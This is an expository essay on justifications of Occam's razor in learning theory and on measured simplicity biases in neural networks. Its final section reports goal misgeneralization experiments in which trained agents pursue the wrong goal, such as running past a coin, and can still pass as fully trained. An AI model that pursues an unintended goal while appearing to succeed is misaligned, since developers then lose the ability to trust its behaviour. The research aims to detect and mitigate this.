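Sterkenburg's "core argument" is that a learner should aim to have the guarantees and must use a class of low capacity to have them, so it should keep its class simple. This is a *means-ends* argument, a form Sterkenburg takes from Kelly's tradition. It supports simplicity as a means to accurate prediction and does not depend on simple classes being more likely to contain the truth.

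Yann LeCun and colleagues applied this reasoning in their 1989 paper on networks that read handwritten digits. They aimed to cut the number of free parameters without losing too much computational power, and expected the resulting lower VC dimension to make correct generalization more probable.

Followed to its limit, this advice would have us choose a class with a single hypothesis, which has the strongest guarantee but leaves nothing to learn. The true risk of the learner's choice is the risk of the best hypothesis in the class plus the extra risk from failing to find it. Low capacity limits only this extra risk. If seabass occupy a round region of the square, a learner restricted to straight lines may reliably find the best line and still mislabel many fish.

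The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected that the theory gives no guidance on finding a small class that contains a good hypothesis. Sterkenburg agrees. He thinks nobody starts an inquiry without beliefs, and that the useful question is how to proceed from them. According to the core argument, people should use the smallest class that honestly expresses what they already believe. If they believe very little, that class may be too large for any useful guarantee.

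### Trade fit for simplicity

Sterkenburg's 2026 paper addresses this problem with Vapnik and Chervonenkis's method of *structural risk minimization*. Before seeing the data, the user lists classes H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, each with finite capacity. Straight lines might come first, then quadratic curves, then cubics. The user also gives each class Hₙ a weight w(n), and the weights must sum to at most 1. The union of the classes can have infinite capacity, as the set of all polynomials does.

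The learner then chooses the hypothesis with the lowest sum of empirical error and a penalty for its class. Up to a constant factor, the penalty is

√[ (VCdim(Hₙ) + ln(1/w(n)) + ln(1/δ)) / m ],

where m is the number of training examples. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of penalty *regularization*.

For the seabass, the capacities come from another exercise in the textbook, in which the VC dimension equals the number of coefficients. A straight line in the plane has three coefficients (for 1, x and y), and a quadratic curve has six (for 1, x, y, x², xy and y²). Suppose m = 1,000, δ = 0.05, each class has a weight of 1/2, and the constant factor is 1.

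| Class | VC dimension | Sum under the root, before dividing by m | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 3 | 3 + 0.69 + 3.00 = 6.69 | 0.082 |
| Quadratic curves | 6 | 6 + 0.69 + 3.00 = 9.69 | 0.098 |

The difference is about 0.017. The learner will therefore draw a curve only if it makes at least 17 fewer mistakes than the best line on the 1,000 photographs. If a line and a curve fit equally well, the line wins, as in the traditional razor. With 100,000 photographs, the curve needs an advantage of only 0.17 percentage points. (The constants in proven bounds are usually larger, which makes the learner more cautious.)

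Sterkenburg's argument for the penalty has the same form as the core argument. A learner must trade fit for simplicity to get a guarantee for a very rich collection of hypotheses, and we should want such a guarantee. The guarantee is weaker than before because the margin now depends on which class contains the best hypothesis, and we don't know that in advance.

He supports the first premise by proving that empirical risk minimization can't provide even this weaker guarantee for any class of infinite capacity. In his proof, a third of the labels are wrong at random, and a learner that only minimizes training errors copies the wrong labels. For any sample size, there is a distribution for which the learner has more than a 1 in 45 chance of doing worse than some fixed hypothesis by at least 1/48. Sterkenburg admits that this doesn't show that every successful method must penalize capacity.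 Cross-validation, for example, might have similar guarantees.

### Who chooses the sequence

The penalty makes the learner prefer lines to curves only because the user put lines in a class of their own. Another user could measure the photographs with x and v = y − x², and start with the separators that are straight in those coordinates. Most of these are parabolas in the original coordinates. They have three coefficients and a VC dimension of 3, and they all belong to the class of quadratic curves. The parabolas get the penalty of 0.082 with this sequence, and nearly every straight line gets the penalty of 0.098, so a sloping line has to make 17 fewer mistakes than the best parabola to be chosen.

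Both users have followed the theory correctly, and each has the same guarantee relative to their own sequence. They can also translate each other's classes without changing any capacity. They disagree about which hypotheses to put in the small class, and capacity doesn't settle that. Sterkenburg accepts that the theory can't justify the standard ordering by degree over another one. The theory does rule out choosing the sequence in hindsight, because the guarantee covers only a sequence that the user fixed before drawing the sample.

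The user is similarly free to choose the weights, and this choice matters most in the description-length version of the method. In that version, the user puts each hypothesis in its own class, so all the capacities are 0 and only the weights affect the penalty. If a hypothesis with a description of L bits gets the weight 2^(−L), hypotheses with longer descriptions get larger penalties. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David introduce this as a formal justification of Occam's razor.

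The argument depends on the description language. In language A from the coin game, "go right" takes one bit and the strange conditional rule takes four. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, their penalties are 0.061 and 0.076. In language B, the penalties are swapped. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude, in a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The guarantee requires that the language be chosen before the data are seen.

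### Simple and complex worlds

A penalty can also delay the discovery of the right class. In *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022) compare learners with and without a penalty, using a simple family and a complex family, neither of which contains the other. The data are generated, with a little noise, by a member of the simple family in a "simple world" and by a member of the complex family in a "complex world". They derive how many examples are enough for each learner to choose from the right family with high probability.

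The table applies their formulas to families with VC dimensions of 3 and 6. It assumes that losses range from 0 to 1, that the best members of the two families differ by 0.1 in expected loss, and that the learner should choose the right family with 95 percent probability.

| World | Examples that suffice without a penalty | Examples that suffice with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | About 19,700 | About 14,200 |
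| Complex | About 19,700 | About 26,200 |

The penalty reduces the number of examples needed by about 5,500 in the simple world and increases it by about 6,500 in the complex one. With enough data, both learners choose correctly in both worlds.

Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues conclude that a preference for simplicity can provably slow learning down. As Sterkenburg notes, this is a little too strong, because the formulas give numbers of examples that are sufficient for learning but may not be necessary. In a particular complex world, the learner with a penalty might still learn faster. The comparison does show that the guarantee is better when the user's ordering suits the world.

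### Is the argument circular?

If the penalty helps only when the truth lies in an early class, then perhaps anyone who uses it is assuming that the truth lies there. Norton, who thinks that only facts about a subject can justify inductions about it, would say that a good ordering reflects such facts. On this view, the theory justifies preferring simplicity only for people who already believe their subject is simple.

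Sterkenburg replies that the guarantee holds for every distribution D, including those for which the best hypothesis is very complex. He borrows Grünwald's remark that a strategy can't be true or false, only "clever" or "stupid", so starting with simple classes can be clever even if the truth is complex.

One version of this reply relies on *consistency*. With a suitable sequence of hypothesis classes, structural risk minimization eventually approaches the lowest possible risk, whatever the truth is. Sterkenburg finds this guarantee too weak because, when the possible inputs can be listed one by one, a learner that nobody would recommend also has it: one that memorizes its examples and answers 0 to everything else.

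His main argument compares what the user could gain and lose. Suppose the learner has 10,000 examples and 100 nested classes of equal weight, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. Without a penalty, the learner has to treat them as one class with a VC dimension of 100.

| Method | Class that contains the best hypothesis | Margin (constant factor of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Any | 0.101 |
| Penalty | 1st | 0.029 |
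| Penalty | 25th | 0.057 |
| Penalty | 100th | 0.104 |

A penalty makes the margin smaller if the best hypothesis is in any of the first 95 classes, and at most about 2 percent larger if it is in one of the last five. The user can accept this trade-off without believing that the truth is simple.

An unlucky user may still be left with a margin too wide to be useful. Sterkenburg answers that the user will probably find out. If the learner picks a hypothesis from an early class, its training error is a good guide to its true risk. A low error suggests that the bet has paid off, and a high one tells the user to look for a better sequence. If the learner picks from a late class despite the penalty, that in itself suggests that the ordering was poor. (A user who then designs a new sequence around the old data needs a fresh sample to get a new guarantee.)

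This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, because the user doesn't have to assume that the truth is simple and gets a warning if the ordering was bad. But a user who put parabolas first can give the same defence. Sterkenburg has shown why a learner should have some ordering, with small classes penalized least, but the choice between lines and parabolas needs a separate justification.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, quote Sterkenburg's core argument in a critique of appeals to the razor. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Sterkenburg doesn't claim to provide one, so their criticism doesn't refute his argument. But his argument can't justify using the razor to judge which hypothesis is probably true.

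### New cases from the old distribution

The guarantees concern a method's reliability before anyone draws a sample. A method that succeeds for 95 percent of samples can still fail on the sample actually drawn, so confidence in a particular hypothesis requires a further argument. The guarantees are also weak for very rich classes of hypotheses. Modern neural networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well without any explicit penalty for complexity, which neither of Sterkenburg's arguments explains.

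The most important assumption for a developer is that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Uniform convergence holds for any D, but the sample and the cases on which we measure the risk must come from the same D.

This is why the theory doesn't solve Goodman's riddle. If every emerald in the sample was examined before T, the guarantee covers only emeralds examined before T, and those are grue exactly when they are green. If the sample were drawn at random from all emeralds, it would soon include one examined after T, and its colour would refute one of the hypotheses.

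The coin game has the same structure. When the coin is always at the right-hand end, "go right" and "reach the coin" both have a true risk of exactly zero. If the coin were somewhere to the agent's left in 1 percent of training levels, training would almost certainly rule out "go right", because the chance of seeing no such level among 1,000 would be about 1 in 23,000. If it were there in only one level in 10,000, that chance would be 90 percent, and "go right" would probably survive training with a true risk of 0.01 percent. The guarantee would be correct, but the same rule would fail every time if users later ran the agent only on levels with the coin to its left.

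Kelly has objected to statistical learning theory on the grounds that beliefs guide actions, and actions can change the distribution we learned from. For example, an agent that always runs right will see little of what is to its left.

In economics, an *identification problem* is a question that more data of the same kind can't answer. Dominitz and Manski's main example is missing data. In July 2025, about two-thirds of households responded to the Current Population Survey, the main source of US employment figures. Surveying more households at the same response rate would give more precise figures for the kind of people who respond, but no information about the others. Researchers need either a different kind of data, such as administrative records, or an assumption about the people who are missing. Similarly, a developer with a million levels in which the coin is on the right needs to either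 move the coin or make an assumption about which rule the training process tends to produce.

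## The simplicity bias measured in neural networks

If a developer can't move the coin, the forecast depends on which rule the training process tends to produce. A neural network computes its output by passing the input through layers of simple units, and training adjusts its *weights*, the numbers on the connections between units. The network's architecture, its random starting weights and the procedure that adjusts them favour some functions over others. On one view, nobody therefore has to choose a description language for a real network, because the network comes with one that we can measure.

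### Functions from random weights

Suppose we set all of a network's weights at random, write down the function it computes, and repeat this many times. Different settings of the weights often give the same function, and some functions turn up far more often than others. The *parameter-to-function map* takes each setting of the weights to the function it gives. The share of random settings that give a function f is its prior probability, P(f). Like any prior, this one corresponds to a description language, in which f takes −log₂ P(f) bits. For example, a function that turns up once in 1,024 tries has a ten-bit description in the network's language.

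*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* measured this prior for functions that take seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and return 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. The network had ten layers of 40 units, enough to compute any of them. Mingard's team drew a full set of weights from a bell curve 100 million times. If all functions had been equally probable, almost certainly none would have appeared twice.

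The team listed each function's 128 outputs in a fixed order and scored their complexity with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens files by finding repeated pieces. The measure gives low scores to strings such as 0000… and 0101…, and high scores to strings that look random. The team used it in place of Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its score, so each extra bit about halved the probability.

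*Supplementary Information*, by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, cites an earlier proof that shows how such a bias can arise in the simplest case. If a single unit has random weights and no constant term, the number of inputs on which it outputs 1 is equally likely to take any value. Far fewer functions output 1 on only two inputs than on half of them, so each of these lopsided functions gets a larger share of the probability. Lopsided functions also tend to be simple.

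The strength of the bias matters because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has probability 2^(−K), every level of complexity has about the same total probability, which is close to what the team found. If the probability fell only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), all the functions at 100 bits would together be 2^40 (about a trillion) times as probable as all those at 20 bits. The network would nearly always produce complex functions, even though each simple function would be far more probable than each complex one.

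### Weakening the bias

Networks might be biased toward simple functions but predict well for some other reason. To test this, Mingard and colleagues needed to change the bias without changing the rest of the network. With ReLU, a popular *activation function* (the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output), the starting weights hardly affect the bias. With the activation function tanh, large starting weights make the network chaotic, so that similar inputs lead to unrelated outputs after enough layers. The team proves that all functions become equally probable as the number of layers in such a network goes to infinity.

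The team trained tanh networks whose starting weights had a spread of either 1 or 8. Each network learned the correct outputs for 64 of the 128 inputs, and the team tested it on the other 64. Networks with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors than those with a spread of 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any given 64 outputs, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance.

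Even in the networks with the wide spread, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions. In another test with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, the narrow-spread networks never reached a function that scored much above 70, and the wide-spread networks never reached one that scored much below 70.

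Most of this bias existed before training. The team multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by a measure of how well functions at that level fit the data, and the result matched the main trends in networks trained by gradient descent. But the optimizer can also add biases, and the team suspects that these explain much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4.

The team also found that a wider spread and more layers increased errors on two standard image sets, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs. These systems were too large for the full calculation. In the article's *Peer Review File*, one referee called the main experiment "extremely unrealistic" and proposed a title that mentioned only ten-layer networks with seven inputs. The team replied that larger networks gave similar results, and that a network able to compute all 2^128 functions has plenty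 of capacity to overfit. This is a good defence of the experiment as a demonstration that such a bias exists and affects prediction, but it doesn't establish how strong the bias is in a large language model.

### What the numbers stand for

Even if a network has its own description language, the developer must still choose how to encode the data. Suppose one laboratory trains a network to predict the colour of emeralds. The first input is 0 for emeralds examined before T and 1 for later ones, and the other inputs describe the stone. The output is 0 for green and 1 for blue. A second laboratory trains an identical network with the same starting weights, but its staff speak the grue language and use 0 for grue and 1 for bleen.

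All the training examples come from before T, so both laboratories supply the same numbers and end up with the same network. If the network outputs 0 for an emerald examined after T, the first laboratory predicts a green emerald and the second a blue one. If it outputs 1, the predictions are reversed. The architecture, starting weights and optimizer cannot favour green over grue, because they act on numbers and people decide what the numbers mean.

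The network therefore fixes a language for functions from numbers to numbers, and the developer supplies the translation to and from those numbers. Forecasting still works, because developers know which translation they are using. But measuring a network's bias can't justify preferring one vocabulary over another.

### Activation functions and tasks

The bias also depends on design choices that have little to do with any theory of simplicity. According to Chang, Wang and Sun's *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), Teney and colleagues found in 2024 that the activation function and the scale of certain internal weights can strengthen or weaken the bias. In 2025, Teney and colleagues trained networks to learn new activation functions and found that different tasks benefit from biases of different strengths. Sterkenburg and colleagues report from the same study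 that ReLU networks are close to optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

Chang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in larger networks. They took CLIP models, which OpenAI trained to match images with text, and replaced their ReLU with an activation function whose smoothness can be adjusted. A setting of 1 gives ordinary ReLU, and lower settings give smoother curves, which should strengthen the bias.

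To check that it did, they needed a measure of simplicity for image networks. An earlier measure blends one picture gradually into another and adds up how much the network's output changes along the way. Chang and colleagues instead blended the pictures' coarse features (such as broad areas of light and dark) and fine detail separately. Their measure is the network's sensitivity to coarse features divided by its sensitivity to fine detail, so a higher number means a stronger bias toward simple functions. The table gives their results for one network, ResNet-50, after further training on each task.

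| | Setting 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier measure | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| New measure | 1.59 | 2.01 | 2.24 | 2.39 |
| Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two variants (%) | 90.74 | 91.04 | 91.79 | 92.05 |
| Average score on wildlife photographs | 34.94 | 36.61 | 36.49 | Not reported |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under one type of adversarial attack (%) | 41.21 | 40.68 | 28.07 | 26.59 |

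A stronger bias helped a little with the small CIFAR-10 photographs, and a slight increase was enough for the more detailed wildlife photographs. Under the adversarial attack, the strongest bias in the table cut accuracy by more than a third. The vision transformer, a different architecture, started with a stronger bias and did best on the wildlife photographs when Chang and colleagues weakened that bias.

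These results make it hard to treat neural networks' preference for simple functions as one fact with one explanation. Changing the activation function changes the prior. The best strength for the simplicity bias also depends on the task, so a strong bias can't be right for every network.

### How far the measures agree

If all reasonable measures of complexity ranked functions in the same order, it would matter less which one we used. There is some evidence that measures agree for functions of a few binary inputs. Mingard and colleagues report that Lempel-Ziv scores correlate well with the number of logical operations needed to write a function down, and with the density of the boundaries between its two outputs. Another group found that *sensitivity*, or how often changing one input changes the output, also correlates well with other measures in language-processing networks.

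But complexity measures that agree over most functions can disagree sharply about particular ones. A short program can compute the function that returns 1 when an odd number of its seven inputs are 1. Yet changing any single input always changes the output, so no function is more complex when complexity is measured by sensitivity. A correlation between measures over all functions may therefore not help a developer predict which of two particular functions a network is more likely to learn.

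There is less evidence for images. When their article appeared, Mingard and colleagues knew of no comparison of complexity measures on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They had used Lempel-Ziv scores for the binary functions and boundary density for the images. In the table above, a change that is 50 percent by the new measure is very small by the earlier one. Chang and colleagues count this in favour of the new measure, partly because it moves in the direction they expected. However, smoother activation functions might reduce sensitivity to fine detail without making the network simpler in any other sense.

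All these measures also take the encoding of the inputs and outputs as given. In the example of the two laboratories, each measure would give the trained network the same score in both, so even perfect agreement among the measures wouldn't settle the choice between green and grue.

### Small weights and short programs

A theorem could connect two measures more firmly than a correlation can. Developers often use *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step of training and usually improves predictions. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves that for one type of network, the size of the smallest weights that can compute a function is closely related to the length of the shortest program for it.

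The theorem concerns *looped* transformers, which apply the same layers again and again and have a memory that grows as they run. They can therefore carry out any program, unlike ordinary networks with a fixed number of layers. Each weight must be a whole multiple of some fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum. The *weight norm* measures the total size of the weights. Let N be the smallest possible sum of squared weights in a network that computes the function f, in units of δ². Then

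N ~ K(f)/log₂ K(f),

which means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit. (Musat proves the same for other powers besides squares.)

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. Every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to N, so a network with norm N has at most N nonzero weights. Listing their positions takes about log₂ N bits each, and describing the rest of the network takes a number of bits proportional to N. Combining this description with a program that simulates such networks gives a program for f. To convert a program into a network, we can store the program in the positions of the nonzero weights in a large, mostly empty grid, so that each one carries many bits. The rest of the network reads the grid and runs the program.

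In Musat's construction, a grid that stores n bits has about n/(log₂ n − 4 log₂ log₂ n) nonzero weights. The count is close to n/log₂ n only when n is enormous, since the second term in the denominator is not negligible for smaller n.

| Length of program (bits) | Nonzero weights by the limiting formula | Nonzero weights in the grid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 50,000 | 375,000 | 7.5 |
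| One billion | 33 million | 97 million | 2.9 |
| One trillion | 25 billion | 54 billion | 2.1 |

The true minimum could be lower, and a better construction might narrow this gap, but the proof doesn't show a close match at realistic sizes. The table also leaves out the weights that read the grid and simulate the reference machine.

The theorem holds for any reference machine, including the one on which the village's witch had a one-bit program, because the invariance constant becomes negligible as K(f) grows. For the same reason, the theorem is useless for close comparisons. If one function has a complexity of 1,000,000 bits and another of 1,000,030, the theorem allows either to have the smaller norm.

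Musat also points out that the theorem is about the best possible network, not what training finds. It also doesn't extend easily to random weights. If we draw the weights of ever larger looped networks independently from the same distribution, either small-norm networks almost never occur or almost all the networks never produce output. So for this architecture, the link between small weights and short programs doesn't give us a prior like the one Mingard's team measured.

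In some claims of this kind, the choice of machine is harder to see. Wan and Mei (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior. Their program for a text includes the model's weights, which can be far longer than the text. They then move the trained weights into the reference machine, so the weights no longer count toward the program's length. The invariance theorem permits this, but the resulting machine contains everything the model learned from its data, so the shortness of programs on that machine can't explain why the model learned those things.

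### A perfect fit without a theorem

Capacity theory doesn't explain *benign interpolation*, in which a model fits its training data perfectly and still predicts well. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in an image dataset with random ones. Standard networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, although there was nothing to learn, so their capacity must be very high in practice as well as in theory. Yet the same networks did well on new images when trained with the true labels, even when the researchers turned off the usual methods for discouraging complexity.

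Noise makes the problem worse for the older theory. Suppose 10 percent of all labels are wrong at random. Even the best possible rule will disagree with 10 percent of new labels, while a network that fits every training label has zero training error. The network's true risk therefore exceeds its training error by at least 10 percentage points, however much data it has. Uniform convergence would make that difference shrink toward zero as the data grows.

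The newer explanations hold that training picks a simple function from the many that fit the training data perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that "simple" now describes a single function, such as one with small weights, instead of a class of functions with low capacity. They know of no theorem about single functions that could replace the one about classes.

The language problem also arises here, as a small example shows. A model predicts a plant's growth by multiplying hours of sun by one weight and litres of water by another, and adding the results. It is trained on a single plant, which had one hour of sun and one litre of water and grew 2 centimetres. Many pairs of weights fit, including 2 and 0. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the pair with the smallest norm, which is 1 and 1. The model then predicts that a plant with an hour of sun and no water will grow 1 centimetre.

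If the developer records water in decilitres, the same plant had 10 units of water. The smallest weights that fit are now about 0.02 for sun and 0.2 for water, and the model predicts growth of 0.02 centimetres without water. Both models have the smallest weights that fit the observation, but their predictions differ because of the choice of units. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that an explanation must show why small weights are good in the encoding the network uses.

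### Bounds for single networks

Wilson answers this criticism most directly. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, he supports his soft preference for simpler functions with a theorem that bounds a single function's errors, and the bound gets tighter as the function's Kolmogorov complexity falls. But they point out that this is essentially structural risk minimization with weights taken from program lengths. Its guarantees therefore depend on the description language, as they did for the rules in the coin game.

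Other researchers have calculated such bounds for real networks. *PAC-Bayes* bounds limit a learner's true risk to its training error plus a penalty, which is small if the learner ends up with functions to which its prior gave a high probability. In the compression version, researchers fix a coding scheme in advance, compress the trained network, and calculate the penalty from the compressed length. Zhou and colleagues in 2019 and Lotfi and colleagues in 2022 obtained *non-vacuous* bounds this way, meaning bounds low enough to be informative.

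Unlike capacity, these bounds can separate the two cases in the random-label experiment. With ten possible labels, each random label contains about 3.3 bits. Under any coding scheme, a network that reproduces them all almost always needs a description of nearly 3.3 bits per training example. The simple bound from the first section limits the error rate to at most about 0.69 times the description length divided by the number of examples. For random labels, this limit is about 230 percent, which rules out no error rate. If a network that fits the true labels compresses to 0.1 bits per example, the limit is about 7 percent.

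Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior. Lotfi and colleagues explain this compressibility by the large amount of structure in real datasets, which is the kind of assumption that needed support. The objection is right about the general explanation but understates what the bounds achieve, because they hold without assuming that the data are simple. Once someone has compressed a particular network, the result is good evidence that it will do well on new cases from the same source. It remains unexplained why training on real data so often leads to compressible networks.

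A related bound in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* shows how little of this depends on simplicity. It uses the probability P(S) that a network with random weights fits the whole training set S. With m examples, the error rate is at most roughly −ln P(S)/m. If random weights fit 64 examples once in 2^16 tries, the limit is about 17 percent. If they fit only once in 2^64 tries, it is 69 percent, which is higher than the error rate from tossing a coin. The formula does not include the complexity of any function, so a network whose prior favoured complex functions would have an equally good bound on data that such functions produced.

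### Where the missing assumption could come from

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to explain why a bias toward simple functions works. One is to assume that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, and accepts that nobody can ultimately justify it. Sterkenburg and colleagues don't think this helps much. The success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but we then can't use that simplicity to explain the success without some independent reason to believe in it. The assumption also depends on a description language, since a world that is simple when described in litres may not be simple in decilitres.

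Another possibility is that people make the data simple. Scientists and engineers decide what to record, sort it into categories and standardise it, and this may leave patterns that a network can find easily. This explanation seems plausible for a carefully labelled set of photographs, but it is weaker for a language model trained on internet text, which developers do much less to shape.

The remaining option is to give up on a general principle and explain each domain separately. The philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward do this for images. They argue that deep networks are well suited to finding the particular statistical regularities of real-world photographs, including complex correlations between pixels and patterns that recur at different scales. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a retreat, because it replaces a principle as general as those of capacity theory with a series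 of findings about particular domains, and because the regularities may not amount to simplicity.

It is nevertheless the option that fits the experiments best. Teney and colleagues found that a bias that suits images can be wrong for tabular data, and Chang and colleagues found differences even between sets of photographs. The option also resembles Norton's view that facts about a subject justify our inferences about it. Such facts can explain why a network trained on photographs does well on more photographs from the same source. But we can't learn from them which of two features the network relies on if both were present in every training photograph.

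## Experiments on which goal or rule a trained model carries to new situations

Researchers can find out which rule a model relies on by training it on data that several rules fit equally well, then testing it on cases where the rules disagree. The result shows which rule the model was biased toward. It supports forecasts based on simplicity only if the researchers measured how simple each rule was before seeing the result, because afterwards they can usually find some sense in which the rule the model used was simpler.

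### Coins, walls and cheese

The coin experiments of 2021 had no such measure. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn goals that were easier than the intended one because those goals used simpler features or gave more frequent feedback. To explain why the agents ran past the coin, the researchers wrote that moving right "appears to be easier for the agent to learn". This is a reasonable guess, but the only evidence for it is the behavior it explains.

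An agent that ignores coins still collects many of them, because they often lie in its path. In the *CoinRun* study, an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end collected 59.13 percent of randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, it left the coin behind, reached the end and jumped up and down forever.

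The coin was always next to a wall, so the agent might have learned "go to the wall" rather than "go right" or "reach the coin". To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated the reward to come. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different rules from the same training levels. Anyone forecasting that "the agent will learn the simplest rule" would have had to specify which part they meant and measure simplicity separately for each.

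The team also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Colour may well be simpler than shape for a network, since a single pixel can reveal it. But if the agent had preferred the line, someone could have argued that shape is simpler, since image networks detect edges in their early layers.

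Far more agents learned to pursue the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2 percent of the training levels. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 percent of each level were enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. The agent kept following the wrong rule for longer in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained it with the cheese in the top right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese placed at random in larger and larger regions around that corner. The agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always earned the reward.

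Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a theorem that explains how this can happen. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the two goals call for different behavior on only a small share of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most that share of the reward. If the share is 2 percent, and training stops within 2 percent of the best possible reward, such an agent can pass as fully trained. The theorem shows only that this is possible. Whether it happens depends on inductive bias, which they explicitly leave out. They recommend training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If the agent ignores the cheese, these will be levels with the cheese away from the corner, so training on them will distinguish the goals and the developer will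 depend less on inductive bias. In their experiments, such methods were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes failed.

Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined a CoinRun agent's internal state and concluded that it did not seem to represent the coin at all. They wanted the agent to ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, but the methods that relied on its internal state triggered requests for help only after the agent had made mistakes. In terms of description languages, the agent seemed to have no word for "coin". It could have acquired one, since agents of the same kind learned to pursue the coin when a few levels required it. Without such levels, training did not reward the network for distinguishing the coin from the scenery.

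### Forecasting the switch from one cue to another

To predict a result of this kind, we need to measure the simplicity of each rule separately. *What they do when in doubt* (2020), a study of networks that turn one sequence into another, uses description length to compare candidate rules. In the simplest version, researchers train a network on ambiguous data, label new inputs according to each rule, and count the bits it takes to encode each set of labels with the network. The network is biased toward the rule whose labels take fewer bits. This method measures the bias precisely but doesn't predict it, because researchers take the measurement after training.

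*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* goes further by measuring the cost of each rule in separate training runs. The task is to say whether a handwritten digit is below 5. Each image offers up to three cues:

- The shape of the digit determines the label, although the researchers can make it less reliable by reversing some labels at random.
- The colour of the digit depends on the label and on which of two "environments" the image comes from. In one environment low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the other the colours are reversed.
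- A watermark, which is a column of black and white pixels at the right-hand edge, identifies the environment. A network that has memorised the watermarks knows how to read the colours.

The researchers concentrated on two versions of the task. In the first, 75 percent of images came from one environment and there was no useful watermark. In the second, the environments were equally common, 15 percent of labels were reversed, and each environment had 50 watermarks. The table shows the best accuracy each cue allows and the number of bits still needed to encode each label when the cue is used perfectly.

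| Cue | Best accuracy, first version | Bits per label | Best accuracy, second version | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 75% | 0.81 | 50% | 1 |
| Shape | 100% | 0 | 85% | 0.61 |
| Watermark and colour together | Not available | – | 100% | 0 |

A better cue may take more bits to describe. The researchers estimated these description lengths using *prequential coding*. In this method, a sender and a receiver both have the images and the same training procedure, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in batches. After each batch, both train a new network on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next batch. The early labels take more bits because the network has learned little. Adding up the extra bits each label took, compared with encoding it using the final network, gives an estimate of the length of the rule the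 network learned.

For example, if each of the first 100 labels takes an extra 0.5 bits to encode, each of the next 400 takes an extra 0.1 bits, and the rest take no extra bits, the rule is 90 bits long. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples. The team measured each cue on images in which they had shuffled all the other cues, so that the network could learn only that one.

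The theory predicts that a network trained on N images will use the cue with the smallest total of (length of the rule) + N × (bits per label). Suppose that in the first version the colour rule took 20 bits and the shape rule 1,000 (both lengths are invented). Colour would have the smaller total for small training sets, but shape would save 0.81 bits on every label, so shape would have the smaller total beyond about 1,200 images. If colour were right 90 percent of the time, shape would save only 0.47 bits per label, and the switch would come at about 2,100 images.

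The team then trained networks on the full images, with training sets of many sizes. They shuffled one cue at a time in the test images to measure how much accuracy fell. In the first version, networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. In the second, they relied on shape first, and on the watermarks once they had enough data to memorise them. Across many variations of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 and were close in absolute terms. As predicted, the first switch took less data when colours were less reliable, and the second took more data when the set of watermarks was larger.

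This is good evidence for a forecast based on simplicity, because the description lengths and the choices they predicted came from separate training runs. The evidence is limited, though, because each network had only two hidden layers and worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, partly because prequential coding requires training so many networks. The theory also predicts a sudden switch, whereas the networks moved gradually from one cue to the other. In the second version, more data led networks to rely on watermarks that would be useless in a new environment instead of the digit's shape.

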